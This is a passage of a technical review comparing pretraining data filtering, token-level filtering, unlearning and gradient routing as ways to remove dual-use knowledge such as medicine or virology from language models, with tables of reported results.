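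The method tends to harm performance on subjects that resemble the forget domain. A model probably represents a biology article much as it represents a medical one, so training that scrambles its representations of medical text will tend to scramble those of biology too. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured this in *DETER*, with medicine as the forget domain. They trained models with up to a billion parameters on a corpus without its most heavily medical documents, which had made up 20% of the tokens, and then applied RMU to these models. The table shows how much the largest model's loss on correct answers rose, compared with a model trained on the full corpus.

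| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |

Filtering alone did noticeable harm to biology, unlike in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Removing a fifth of the tokens is a much larger cut, medicine overlaps a lot with biology, and loss is a more sensitive measure than a multiple-choice score. RMU then more than doubled the damage to biology. But it nearly quadrupled the damage to medicine, so it harmed biology less than the filter did relative to how much it suppressed medicine. The same was true at the three smaller sizes. RMU does have side effects, but these results don't show that it is less precise than filtering. Its greater weakness is still that a little fine-tuning can undo it.

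O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a related method that trains the model so that its representations of harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. It produced the clearest general loss in their experiments. On HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations that has nothing to do with viruses, the unfiltered model's score fell from 55.8% to 50.5%, and the score of the model trained with the blocklist throughout fell from 55.9% to 48.0%.

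A variant that adds adversarial training avoided most of this. Applied to the unfiltered model, it left the HellaSwag score at 54.9% and cut the multiple-choice score on threats to 27.4%, lower than any filter did. MMLU fell by 2.2 points, slightly more than with the filters. So unlearning doesn't have to reduce general ability much more than filtering does, but the result seems to depend a lot on the unlearning method.

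### Removed information in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about biological threats. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same research.

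This is a serious limit for safety because many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model. That is true of facts that are easy to look up, but a model might still help by finding scattered papers and explaining them.

The result is encouraging because the filter removed facts about biological threats but left most of the model's ability to understand a technical passage about them. The filtered model still did slightly worse, which suggests that background knowledge helps a little. A developer could give trusted scientists a model connected to a restricted database, and give everyone else the same model without the database.

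The test was easy because the prompt always included the abstract that contained the answer. Real work would involve choosing among many papers, some of them wrong, and a model with no background in the subject might be much worse at that.

Commenters on O'Brien's online summary of the research raised the related objection that a capable model could work out much of the missing information from general chemistry and physics, even without a search tool. Preventing that would mean removing most of science from the corpus or weakening the model's reasoning, and either would harm the model far more than the filters tested so far. Nobody has shown that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can reconstruct dangerous knowledge this way, but a result at that size is weak evidence about what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

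### From a tenth of the corpus to most of it

EleutherAI writes that its team was surprised by how little removing about 10% of the training data harmed the model, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. That conclusion is reasonable for safety filters, but it doesn't follow that a developer could remove history, law, cooking and everything else unrelated to programming with similarly little harm.

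One reason is the amount of data removed. *Scaling Laws for Code* found an exponent of about 0.3 for training data, which means that removing 9% of the tokens without replacing them raises the data term in the loss formula by about 3%, while removing 90% doubles it. O'Brien and colleagues avoided even the small increase by repeating a few documents. After a 90% cut, a developer would have to train on every remaining document ten times or find a great deal of new text.

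A deleted virology paper also teaches grammar, how to follow an argument and how to read a table, but so do millions of other documents. As the cut grows, fewer of these substitutes remain, so each further deletion could do more harm. The results at 10% can't show where that would start. When Glarou and Jaggi cut 20%, loss on the general documents that survived the filter still fell slightly, perhaps because the model trained on more of them.

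How close the removed subject is to the target task probably matters more than either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering one domain can do substantial unintended harm in another, and gives offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as an example of abilities that are hard to separate. A developer who wants a programming model that can't attack computers would have to filter text about software flaws, which programmers need to avoid them. The biology experiments are a poor guide to how much that filtering would harm the model's programming ability.

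### What developers have disclosed

When O'Brien and colleagues published their results in August 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the effect. A study Anthropic published the same month is a partial exception. It describes the method and the effect, but it covers experimental models rather than a released product, gives the model's size only as "medium" and doesn't give the share of the corpus removed.

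Later accounts are less favourable to filtering. An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse wrote in 2026 that removing only material directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. The employee expected that an effective filter would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. The employee gave no figures, but this account is compatible with the published study, in which the filtered model kept two thirds of its lead over guessing and stricter filters mainly hurt chemistry and biology. O'Brien has also said that the positive results are hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI, but did not identify the OpenAI results.

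Companies seem to rely mostly on other safeguards. In describing the removable modules that Roland and colleagues developed, Anthropic says companies today limit access to dangerous knowledge by training models to refuse and by using classifiers to screen inputs and outputs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the pretraining corpus but left filters for specific harms, such as biological weapons, for future models. The report's description of this filtering doesn't include the amount removed or any effect on ability.

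Even when a developer announces a substantial filter, its effect on the model's performance may remain unknown. The makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded viral genomes from its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. Finding out would require training a second model on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues could afford to do this at 6.9 billion parameters, with a budget of $476,000 for all their pretraining runs, but few research groups could afford it at the scale of a leading commercial model.

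## Filtering out medicine token by token

A filter that deletes whole documents also deletes the harmless text in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) deleted single tokens instead. They report that this removed far more of the unwanted subject than a document filter did, and did less damage to a closely related one.

Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, which is too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They therefore used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as a stand-in for the harmless knowledge closely related to it. They trained the models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because even the largest ones did badly on the relevant tests after training on ordinary web text.

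The researchers counted symptoms, treatments, virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy or non-medical genetics. Since most biology courses also cover human physiology, some loss on biology questions was likely however well the filter worked.

### Labelling the tokens

Whether a word is medical depends on the words around it. "Virus" may appear in an article about influenza or one about computer security. To label tokens in context, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognizable kind of text. They took a published autoencoder for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and used Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe what each feature responds to. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify which descriptions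 were medical. After they discarded the unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained.

A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four standard deviations above their average. One feature wasn't enough, because a broad "health" feature also responds to biochemistry. The label then spread to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and kept spreading until no more tokens qualified. This step catches phrases such as "insert the catheter", where the whole instruction is medical knowledge although only the last word is a medical term.

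Running a model with 9 billion parameters over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers labelled a sample of 128,000 documents and used 8.2 million tokens from it to train a classifier that needs much less. The classifier combines two small language models, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards, so it can use the words on both sides of a token. It disagrees with the original labels on about 11% of tokens.

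When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. The classifier's training labels can be fairly coarse, though. They also had Claude label whole sentences or documents, gave every token the label of the text around it, and trained the token classifier on those labels. The resulting filters were only slightly worse. Coarse labels could help a developer who wants to remove a subject for which no autoencoder has suitable features.

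### Ignoring a token or replacing it

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The ferry left late because the captain had appendicitis", and the classifier marks only the last word. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of handling marked words.

The first is loss masking. The model still reads "appendicitis" but isn't trained to predict it. The text stays coherent, so the model can learn normally from whatever comes next. However, it can still learn something about appendicitis, because knowing what the word means may help it predict the following sentence.

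The second is removal, which replaces the medical word with a placeholder that means "hidden". The training procedure ignores the placeholder too. The model never sees the medical word, but it has to learn from sentences with missing words.

### How much medicine is left

Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown, the inverse of the compute ratio, using unfiltered models of different sizes as the baseline. With token removal, the largest model did as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with over 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold.

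Model sizes make these numbers easier to picture. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so training compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. An unfiltered model with 7,000 times less compute would have about

$$\frac{1.8 \text{ billion}}{\sqrt{7{,}000}} \approx 22 \text{ million}$$

parameters. The same calculation for document filtering gives about 330 million. So the document filter left a model with 1.8 billion parameters knowing about as much medicine as one a fifth of its size, while token removal left it knowing as much as a tiny model that can barely write.

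The 7,000-fold slowdown is less exact than it looks because it seems to come from extending the fitted line well beyond the smallest unfiltered model. That model had 61 million parameters and, by the same reasoning, used about 900 times less compute than the largest. A slowdown of at least several hundredfold is much safer to rely on, and it would still be far larger than the slowdown from document filtering.

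The slowdown grew with model size for every kind of filter, which is encouraging for filtering the training data of much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Filtering also has to start early, since starting it 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

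Loss can overstate how much medical knowledge filtering removes, since masking intervenes directly on the loss for medical tokens. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the largest models to answer questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On open questions that people commonly search for, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models trained with token filtering answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. (The paper gives the reduction as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another.) One token-filtered model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Both kinds of token-filtered model started discussing temperatures in degrees Celsius when asked how to tell a cold from Covid.

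The knowledge was also hard to put back. Bringing the largest model up to the unfiltered model's level on medical text took 13 times as much fine-tuning after token removal as after RMU.

### The cost to neighbouring subjects

Token filtering slightly lowered multiple-choice scores in biology and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or in non-science subjects. Glarou and Jaggi found a similar pattern when they filtered out medical documents.

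These tests would probably miss a small loss, because models of this size don't know much about any of the subjects. Rathi and Radford also didn't test programming. The general science questions come from MMLU, whose science subjects include some computer science, but answering a question about algorithms is a very different skill from writing a working program.

An older experiment supports the idea that how much worse a model gets at a subject depends on how close that subject is to the removed one. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the Pile, a corpus of many sources, leaving out one group of sources at a time. They tested each model on 27 sets of questions. The closest match to removing medicine was leaving out PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers that made up 15% of the corpus.

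Their results need careful interpretation because nearly every removal seemed to hurt the same kinds of question. Compared with the model trained on the full corpus, scores on common-sense questions fell by 5.9% without PubMed, 5.8% without code and 4.4% without Wikipedia. The full-corpus model may have scored well on those questions by chance, since the researchers trained each model only once. A fairer comparison is between the model without PubMed and the average of the eight models that each lacked something else.

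| Questions about | Without PubMed | Average of the other eight removals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine and school science | −5.8 | −0.9 | −4.9 |
| Academic subjects | −1.5 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Common sense | −5.9 | −4.7 | −1.2 |
| Web pages and news | −3.0 | −4.3 | +1.3 |
| Wikipedia articles | −0.3 | −1.8 | +1.5 |
| Books | +3.9 | +1.4 | +2.5 |

Only the first difference is large. Three of the four tests in that row cover general school science, so the loss on strictly biomedical questions was probably larger. The other differences are about as big as chance would produce with only one training run per model.

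The effect of removing a source depends both on how close it is to the task and on whether other sources cover the same material. When Longpre and colleagues removed academic papers, scores on academic questions rose by 2.2%. When they removed general web pages, which made up about twice as much of the corpus, those scores fell by 5.9%. They suggest that the web pages and books also contain plenty of academic material. By the same reasoning, a developer who deletes a set of medical journals but keeps the biology textbooks would do little harm to a model's knowledge of biology, and might not remove much of its knowledge of medicine either.

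### Why a precise filter costs less

A filter can miss unwanted text or remove useful text. Recall is the share of the unwanted text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of the removed text that was unwanted. A developer can nearly always raise recall by making the filter stricter, but precision then falls because the filter removes more of the useful text too.

Filtering out whole documents is a poor way to remove medical text because that text is scattered across so many of them. According to the token classifier, about 77% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu contained medical tokens, but the document classifier flagged only 18% of all documents. Well over half of the documents therefore contained some medical text and still passed the document filter. Only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so the filter also removed a lot of non-medical text. Adjusting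 its threshold could reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other.

Rathi and Radford compared the two methods by training models with 521 million parameters and setting each filter to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. As the filters removed more tokens, the models got worse at predicting both medical and biological text. But when the two filters made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the models trained with the token filter were better at predicting biological text.

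The damage to biology has to grow as the filter removes more of the corpus. Suppose a tenth of the corpus is medical. A perfect filter set to remove 10% of the tokens would take all of the medical ones and no others. Set to remove 50%, it would have to take 40 non-medical tokens for every 10 medical ones, which is 44% of all the non-medical text. The classifier removes tokens in order of how medical they look, so biology would be among the first subjects to go and Roman history among the last. The less precise the filter is, the further the damage spreads from neighbouring subjects to the rest of the corpus.

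The experiments with loss masking fit this account. As the models grew, more aggressive filters came closer to producing a model that is bad at medicine and good at everything else, but they also made the models worse at everything. Rathi and Radford think that a large model can learn the retained subjects from whatever text survives, so a developer with a poor classifier could filter aggressively and compensate by training a bigger model. This would work only for a developer with compute to spare, and for others a better classifier takes less compute. Running Rathi and Radford's classifier took a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

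### Ordinary requests and refusals

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on example conversations and gave them 3,000 non-medical requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answers were relevant, coherent and correct. The filtered models did very slightly worse than the unfiltered one, but the difference may be due to chance because they tested only one training run of each model. This is more direct evidence about instruction following than O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

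Users may still ask medical questions of a model that knows no medicine, and a confident wrong answer is worse than no answer. The obvious solution is to teach the model to refuse. Filtering could make that harder, because a model that has never learned about a subject may not recognize questions about it.

The researchers fine-tuned each model to refuse health questions with a one-sentence reply and to answer Alpaca requests normally, then tested it on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the fine-tuning three times.

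| Pretraining filter | New health questions | New everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| Loss masking | Slightly fewer refusals than the unfiltered model | Answered normally |
| Token removal | About twice as many refusals as the unfiltered model | Answered normally |
| Document filtering | Refused only a little more often than everyday requests | Many refusals |

The last row shows damage to the retained abilities that a test of knowledge would not detect. A coding assistant that refuses harmless requests is less useful even if it still has the knowledge to fulfil them.

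Whether the document-filtered model refuses harmless requests may depend on how it learns to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single special token instead of a written refusal, the document-filtered model rarely refused everyday requests. It still refused health questions somewhat less reliably than the unfiltered model, and token removal again worked best.

### Toxic text is different

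These results seem to contradict earlier research on toxic text (insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups of people). In those studies, removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at recognizing it, or harder to train to stop producing it.

Longpre and colleagues scored the documents in C4, a cleaned web corpus, with an automatic toxicity detector and removed those above a chosen threshold. They measured recognition by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples of offensive text and testing it on new ones. They measured generation by counting how often the model's continuations of a prompt were toxic. They also tested each model on ordinary questions unrelated to toxicity. The table gives percentage changes from the model trained on all of C4.

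| Data kept | Recognizing toxic text | Generating toxic text | Answering ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |
| 92%, with the least toxic text removed | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |

Heavier filtering made the models much less toxic, but also somewhat worse at spotting toxicity. The drop in recognition was small until the last step, where most of it came from DynaHate, a collection of hateful messages that people wrote to fool detectors. Still, recognition fell at each stricter threshold, and it also fell in a second series of models trained on the Pile.

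The loss on ordinary questions is more relevant here. Longpre and colleagues point out that having less text to learn from may cause it. The filter's imprecision is another likely cause. The documents that the detector marked as toxic were longer and better written on average than the rest, and in the Pile, books contained both the most profanity and some of the best prose. A toxicity filter therefore removes a lot of good writing to get rid of a few scenes. The last row is also evidence that the amount of text isn't the only cause, because removing the least toxic 8% of the corpus improved the scores.

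Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied the effect of adding toxic data rather than removing it. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive discussion, up to 25% of the corpus. They then tried several ways to make the trained models less toxic. They prompted the models to answer respectfully. They also used steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way as the model writes, and DPO, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

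The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one whose corpus was 10% 4chan. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better in every column.

| Treatment | Toxicity on ToxiGen, C4 alone → 10% 4chan | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 | 2.60 → 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 | 2.62 → 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 | 2.63 → 2.65 |
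| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 | 2.88 → 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 → 27.5 | 29.7 → 13.0 | 2.71 → 2.73 |

The model that had learned from 4chan was more toxic than the other model without treatment, but less toxic after any of the treatments. Strong steering exaggerates this advantage because it damaged the 4chan model's general language ability much more than the other model's. But the 4chan model was still less toxic after weak steering or DPO, which raised the loss by almost the same amount in both models.

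Leaving out 4chan barely affected these models' general ability. Their average on eight standard tests was 52% without it and 51% to 52% with it. In a comparison with equal amounts of training text, MMLU scores rose from 31.2% with no 4chan to 32.8% when 4chan made up 20% of the text, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. None of these scores is far above guessing, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

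### Why the two kinds of filtering differ

Li and colleagues explain their result in terms of how a model stores concepts. A network usually represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them have to overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \, |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the unit-length direction for concept $i$. A value near 0 means that changing the concept doesn't disturb the others, and a value near 1 means that it shares its direction with another concept. In a toy network that represented 12 patterns in four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples reduced the difference. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little of it has no separate direction for it, so steering away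 from toxicity also disturbs unrelated concepts.

Rathi and Radford argue that medicine is different, though that account would seem to predict trouble there too, since a filtered model has seen very little of it. Toxic remarks mostly consist of ordinary words, so a model has to know how people use those words to hurt each other. Medical questions contain words that a filtered model has hardly ever learned from. To refuse these questions, it only has to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is much easier.

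They tested this by checking which distinctions the filtered models could still make. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model. The same method worked much less well for telling neurology from infectious disease, as one would expect if the filtered models represented all of medicine as a single unfamiliar subject. This result also means a developer couldn't easily train such a model to refuse questions about one removed subject and respond differently to another.

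The explanation is plausible, but the studies differ in filtering method as well as subject. The toxicity studies added or removed whole documents, and in Rathi and Radford's experiments, document filtering also made refusals less reliable. Some of the difference may therefore come from filtering documents rather than tokens. Removing toxic text token by token and repeating the refusal test would show how much.

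Other evidence suggests that behaviour is harder to filter out than knowledge. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an experiment with 25,000 fine-tuning documents. The researchers estimated how much each document contributed to a given behaviour, removed the top 10% and retrained the model. For every behaviour except refusal, this worked no better than removing 10% of the documents at random. A model can apparently learn a behaviour from weak hints spread across thousands of examples, but it can hardly learn how to treat a blood clot from text that never mentions one.

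Token filtering may be harder for a developer who wants a programming model that can't write malware. Malicious programs use the same commands as ordinary ones, so they contain little special vocabulary that a token filter could catch. They differ mostly in their purpose, and a filter precise enough to detect that would have to be quite good at interpreting code.

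## Confining dual-use knowledge to removable parts of a model

Training on filtered text produces a model with fixed gaps, so a developer who also wants a fuller version for virologists has to train a second model. Gradient routing provides both versions from one training run. The model learns from all of the text, but the developer controls which parameters learn from which subject and can later delete the ones that hold virology. In the largest experiment, the model left after deletion had the general ability of an ordinary model trained with about 4% less compute, compared with about 2% less for filtering. But the dual-use text in that experiment amounted to only 1% of the general text, so the result is weak evidence about much larger cuts.

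### Controlling which parameters learn

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask before the adjustment. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \, m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $m(x)$ has one entry for each parameter, which is 1 if training on this text may change the parameter and 0 if not. All the parameters can still contribute to the prediction.

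In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) found that the mask affects more text than it covers. They trained a model with 303 million parameters and confined what it learned from the single token "California" to one dimension of its residual stream. After training, that dimension was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. They call this absorption. Once one region of the network has features useful for a subject, those features also help predict related text. This leaves smaller errors on that text, so the rest of the network learns less from it.

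Their virology test shows that deletion can do a lot of damage. In a 700-million-parameter model, they routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on biology text. A short repair on web text, followed by brief retraining on two biology documents, reduced the increases to 0.032 on web text and 0.182 on biology text. The remaining increase on web text is about 1.1% of the loss, which is like losing a fifth of the training compute under the illustrative exponent of −0.05 used earlier. A longer repair might have recovered more.

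### The GRAM procedure

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) so that the network works with or without its removable parts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every feed-forward layer for each dual-use subject. The original network is the core. In the main experiment, each module was a tenth as wide as the core's feed-forward layers.
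2. On general text, the core always learns. For a fifth of these batches, the software also switches on a random module, which gets the core used to working alongside one.
3. On dual-use text, the core and the matching module make the prediction together. The module always learns from it, but the core learns from only about half of these batches.
4. After training, the developer deletes the modules for the unwanted subjects. Four modules allow 16 combinations.

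Letting the core learn from some of the dual-use text is a compromise between keeping general ability and removing dual-use knowledge. In a smaller test, Roland and colleagues used children's stories, with topics such as alien encounters in place of dangerous subjects. When the core never learned from stories on those topics, its compute ratio on the other stories was 0.90. When it always did, that ratio rose to 0.97, but the ratio on the removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. A small model evidently learns some ordinary English from stories about aliens too, and a stricter separation keeps more of that English out of the core.

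### Four subjects in a model with 800 million parameters

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues used 16 billion tokens of general text, about 83% of it web pages, 15% code and 1% scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens on each of four subjects. For virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity, the text came from papers. For the fourth subject, specialised programming, it was code in Lisp.

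They compared five versions of the model, one without any of the four subjects and four that each kept one. Filtering required a separate training run for each version. LoRA started from a model trained only on general text and added small trainable matrices for each subject. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the removed subjects. All figures in the table are compute ratios. The last column gives the ratios for the removed subjects after an adversary fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens of each.

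| Method | General text | Kept subject | Removed subjects | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, deleting GRAM's modules did not degrade general performance, but GRAM's ratio of 0.959 on general text is equivalent to losing about 4% of the training compute. The margins of error on the first two figures in that column are more than 0.04, so this experiment alone can't show that GRAM reduces general performance more than filtering does. However, GRAM was also 0.006 to 0.031 below filtering at all seven model sizes that Roland and colleagues tried, so it probably does reduce performance slightly more.

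Filtering's low figure for the kept subject suggests a much larger loss. Roland and colleagues think GRAM did better because it trained on all four subjects, which may help one another. But the way they grouped the training data may explain much of the gap. The software adds up gradients from several small batches before each update. In the baseline, those batches mixed general and dual-use text, while in the other runs each update used only one kind. When they trained an unfiltered model with 200 million parameters on one kind of text per update, its ratio was only 0.76 on the dual-use subjects and 0.95 on general text. They had adjusted GRAM's settings to compensate for this, so the column isn't a fair comparison of GRAM with filtering.

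GRAM's ratio also varied widely around the average for removed subjects. With only the virology module left in, it was 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Lisp looks unlike most other code, so the core had learned little that helped to predict it. Training on general text had already given the core much of what it needed to predict cybersecurity papers, and deleting a module can't remove that.

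Leaving modules in also makes the model worse on general text. With all four switched on, the ratio fell from 0.960 to 0.902, the lowest of any version. Roland and colleagues never trained the model with all four on at once.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The scaling runs kept virology and removed the other three subjects. Larger models were trained on more text, and dual-use text stayed at 1% of the amount of general text. Each cell lists the ratio for filtering, followed by the ratio for GRAM.

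| Parameters | General text | Virology (kept) | Removed subjects | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.927, 0.921 | 0.902, 0.939 | 0.665, 0.704 | 1.051, 1.089 |
| 200 million | 0.912, 0.900 | 0.931, 0.956 | 0.540, 0.567 | 0.787, 0.843 |
| 800 million | 0.991, 0.960 | 0.907, 0.985 | 0.491, 0.494 | 0.579, 0.613 |
| 2 billion | 0.969, 0.943 | 0.962, 1.018 | 0.427, 0.434 | 0.474, 0.502 |
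| 5 billion | 0.977, 0.957 | 1.006, 1.506 | 0.419, 0.420 | 0.449, 0.448 |

Larger models fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on everything else. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on virology or nuclear physics mostly by learning general features of language, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned those features, so more of its improvement depends on text about the subject. Roland and colleagues note, however, that in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

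GRAM's figure of 1.506 for virology at 5 billion parameters is an anomaly. Taken literally, it means that the baseline would have needed 50% more training to match GRAM on virology. Roland and colleagues attribute it to a setting that strengthens learning from dual-use text. They had turned this setting up in the smaller runs to make up for the way they grouped the batches, and they left it high at 5 billion parameters even though they mixed the batches properly there. They expect that correcting it would bring virology back to about the level of filtering and slightly improve the result on general text.

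The grouping problem also affects the general-text column. Below 5 billion parameters, filtering seems to lose up to 9% of the training compute, but an unfiltered model trained with the same grouping lost 5% at 200 million parameters. The 5-billion-parameter runs therefore give the cleanest comparison, with a loss of 2.3% for filtering and 4.3% for GRAM. Each figure comes from a single run, so either could be off by a few points.

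### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a related method, Selective Gradient Masking, on a larger share of a corpus. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. Articles labelled as biology updated only those parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched those parameters off so the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network.

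They compared this with a narrow filter, which removed only biology, and a broad one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They report the penalty as a percentage of training compute, and the table shows these percentages as compute ratios.

| Text | Selective Gradient Masking | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture, geography, history and society | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
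| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Biology | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Masking removed slightly more biology than the narrow filter did, but it reduced performance on general subjects by the equivalent of 5% of the training compute (the paper reports 6% elsewhere), while filtering improved it. The filtered models trained for the same number of steps, with other articles replacing the ones removed, whereas masking uses those steps to train on biology that the developer then deletes.

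The narrow filter's gain is suspiciously large. It was equivalent to 10% more compute, but removing 3.7% of the tokens leaves room for only about 4% more of everything else. Biology may have been taking up capacity in a small network, or the curves that convert loss into compute may be off by several percentage points. If they are, the 5% penalty is equally uncertain.

Masking did far more damage in medicine, chemistry and earth science, where it lost 38% of the compute and the narrow filter lost 7%. Absorption probably explains some of this. Medical articles contain a lot of biology, so they would have trained the biology parameters too, and deleting those parameters would have removed some medicine. Shilov and colleagues emphasise that masking removes more biology for any given loss on neighbouring subjects. That matters to a developer who worries mainly about how much biology the model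 retains, but the narrow filter was clearly better at preserving neighbouring skills.

These settings also produced a poor full version. Before deletion, the model knew only as much biology as a baseline trained with 15% of the compute. Looser masking raised that figure to 70% before deletion, with almost no loss in general subjects, but left it at 12% after deletion. A developer who wants both a full and a narrow version therefore has to accept a less complete removal.

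### When labels are missing

The case for routing is much stronger when the developer can't find all of the unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. When a fifth of it (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the largest model ended up with as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. That is 0.7% of what a filter that missed the same text would have let through. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

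Masked models were worse at English than filtered models across most combinations of labelling errors, and the gap was widest when the labels were accurate. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model's final loss on English was about equal to a filtered model's loss after 80% of its training.

Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels from a 400-million-parameter model's training data. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module switched on, while filtering treated it as general text. GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, GRAM scored 0.957 and filtering scored 0.986.

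A filter with perfect labels scored only 0.92 on general text in the same experiment. Roland and colleagues think the dual-use text that the imperfect filter left in helped with everything else. But that text was only about half a percent of the corpus, so it seems unlikely to be worth 7% of the training compute. Differences between runs may explain some of the gap.

Both experiments removed labels at random. A real classifier makes systematic mistakes, such as missing dangerous advice in an informal forum post because it was trained on scientific papers. Absorption might still work in that case, as it did for "Oregon" and "Texas", but Roland and colleagues list this as an open question.

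### What a cut of 1% can show about programming

In the 800-million-parameter experiment, filtering gave a compute ratio of 0.992, about what deleting a random 1% of a corpus would give. The result therefore doesn't show that dual-use text was especially useful or harmful to the rest of the model. With a margin of 0.047, the true figure could be anything from a 5% loss to a 4% gain.

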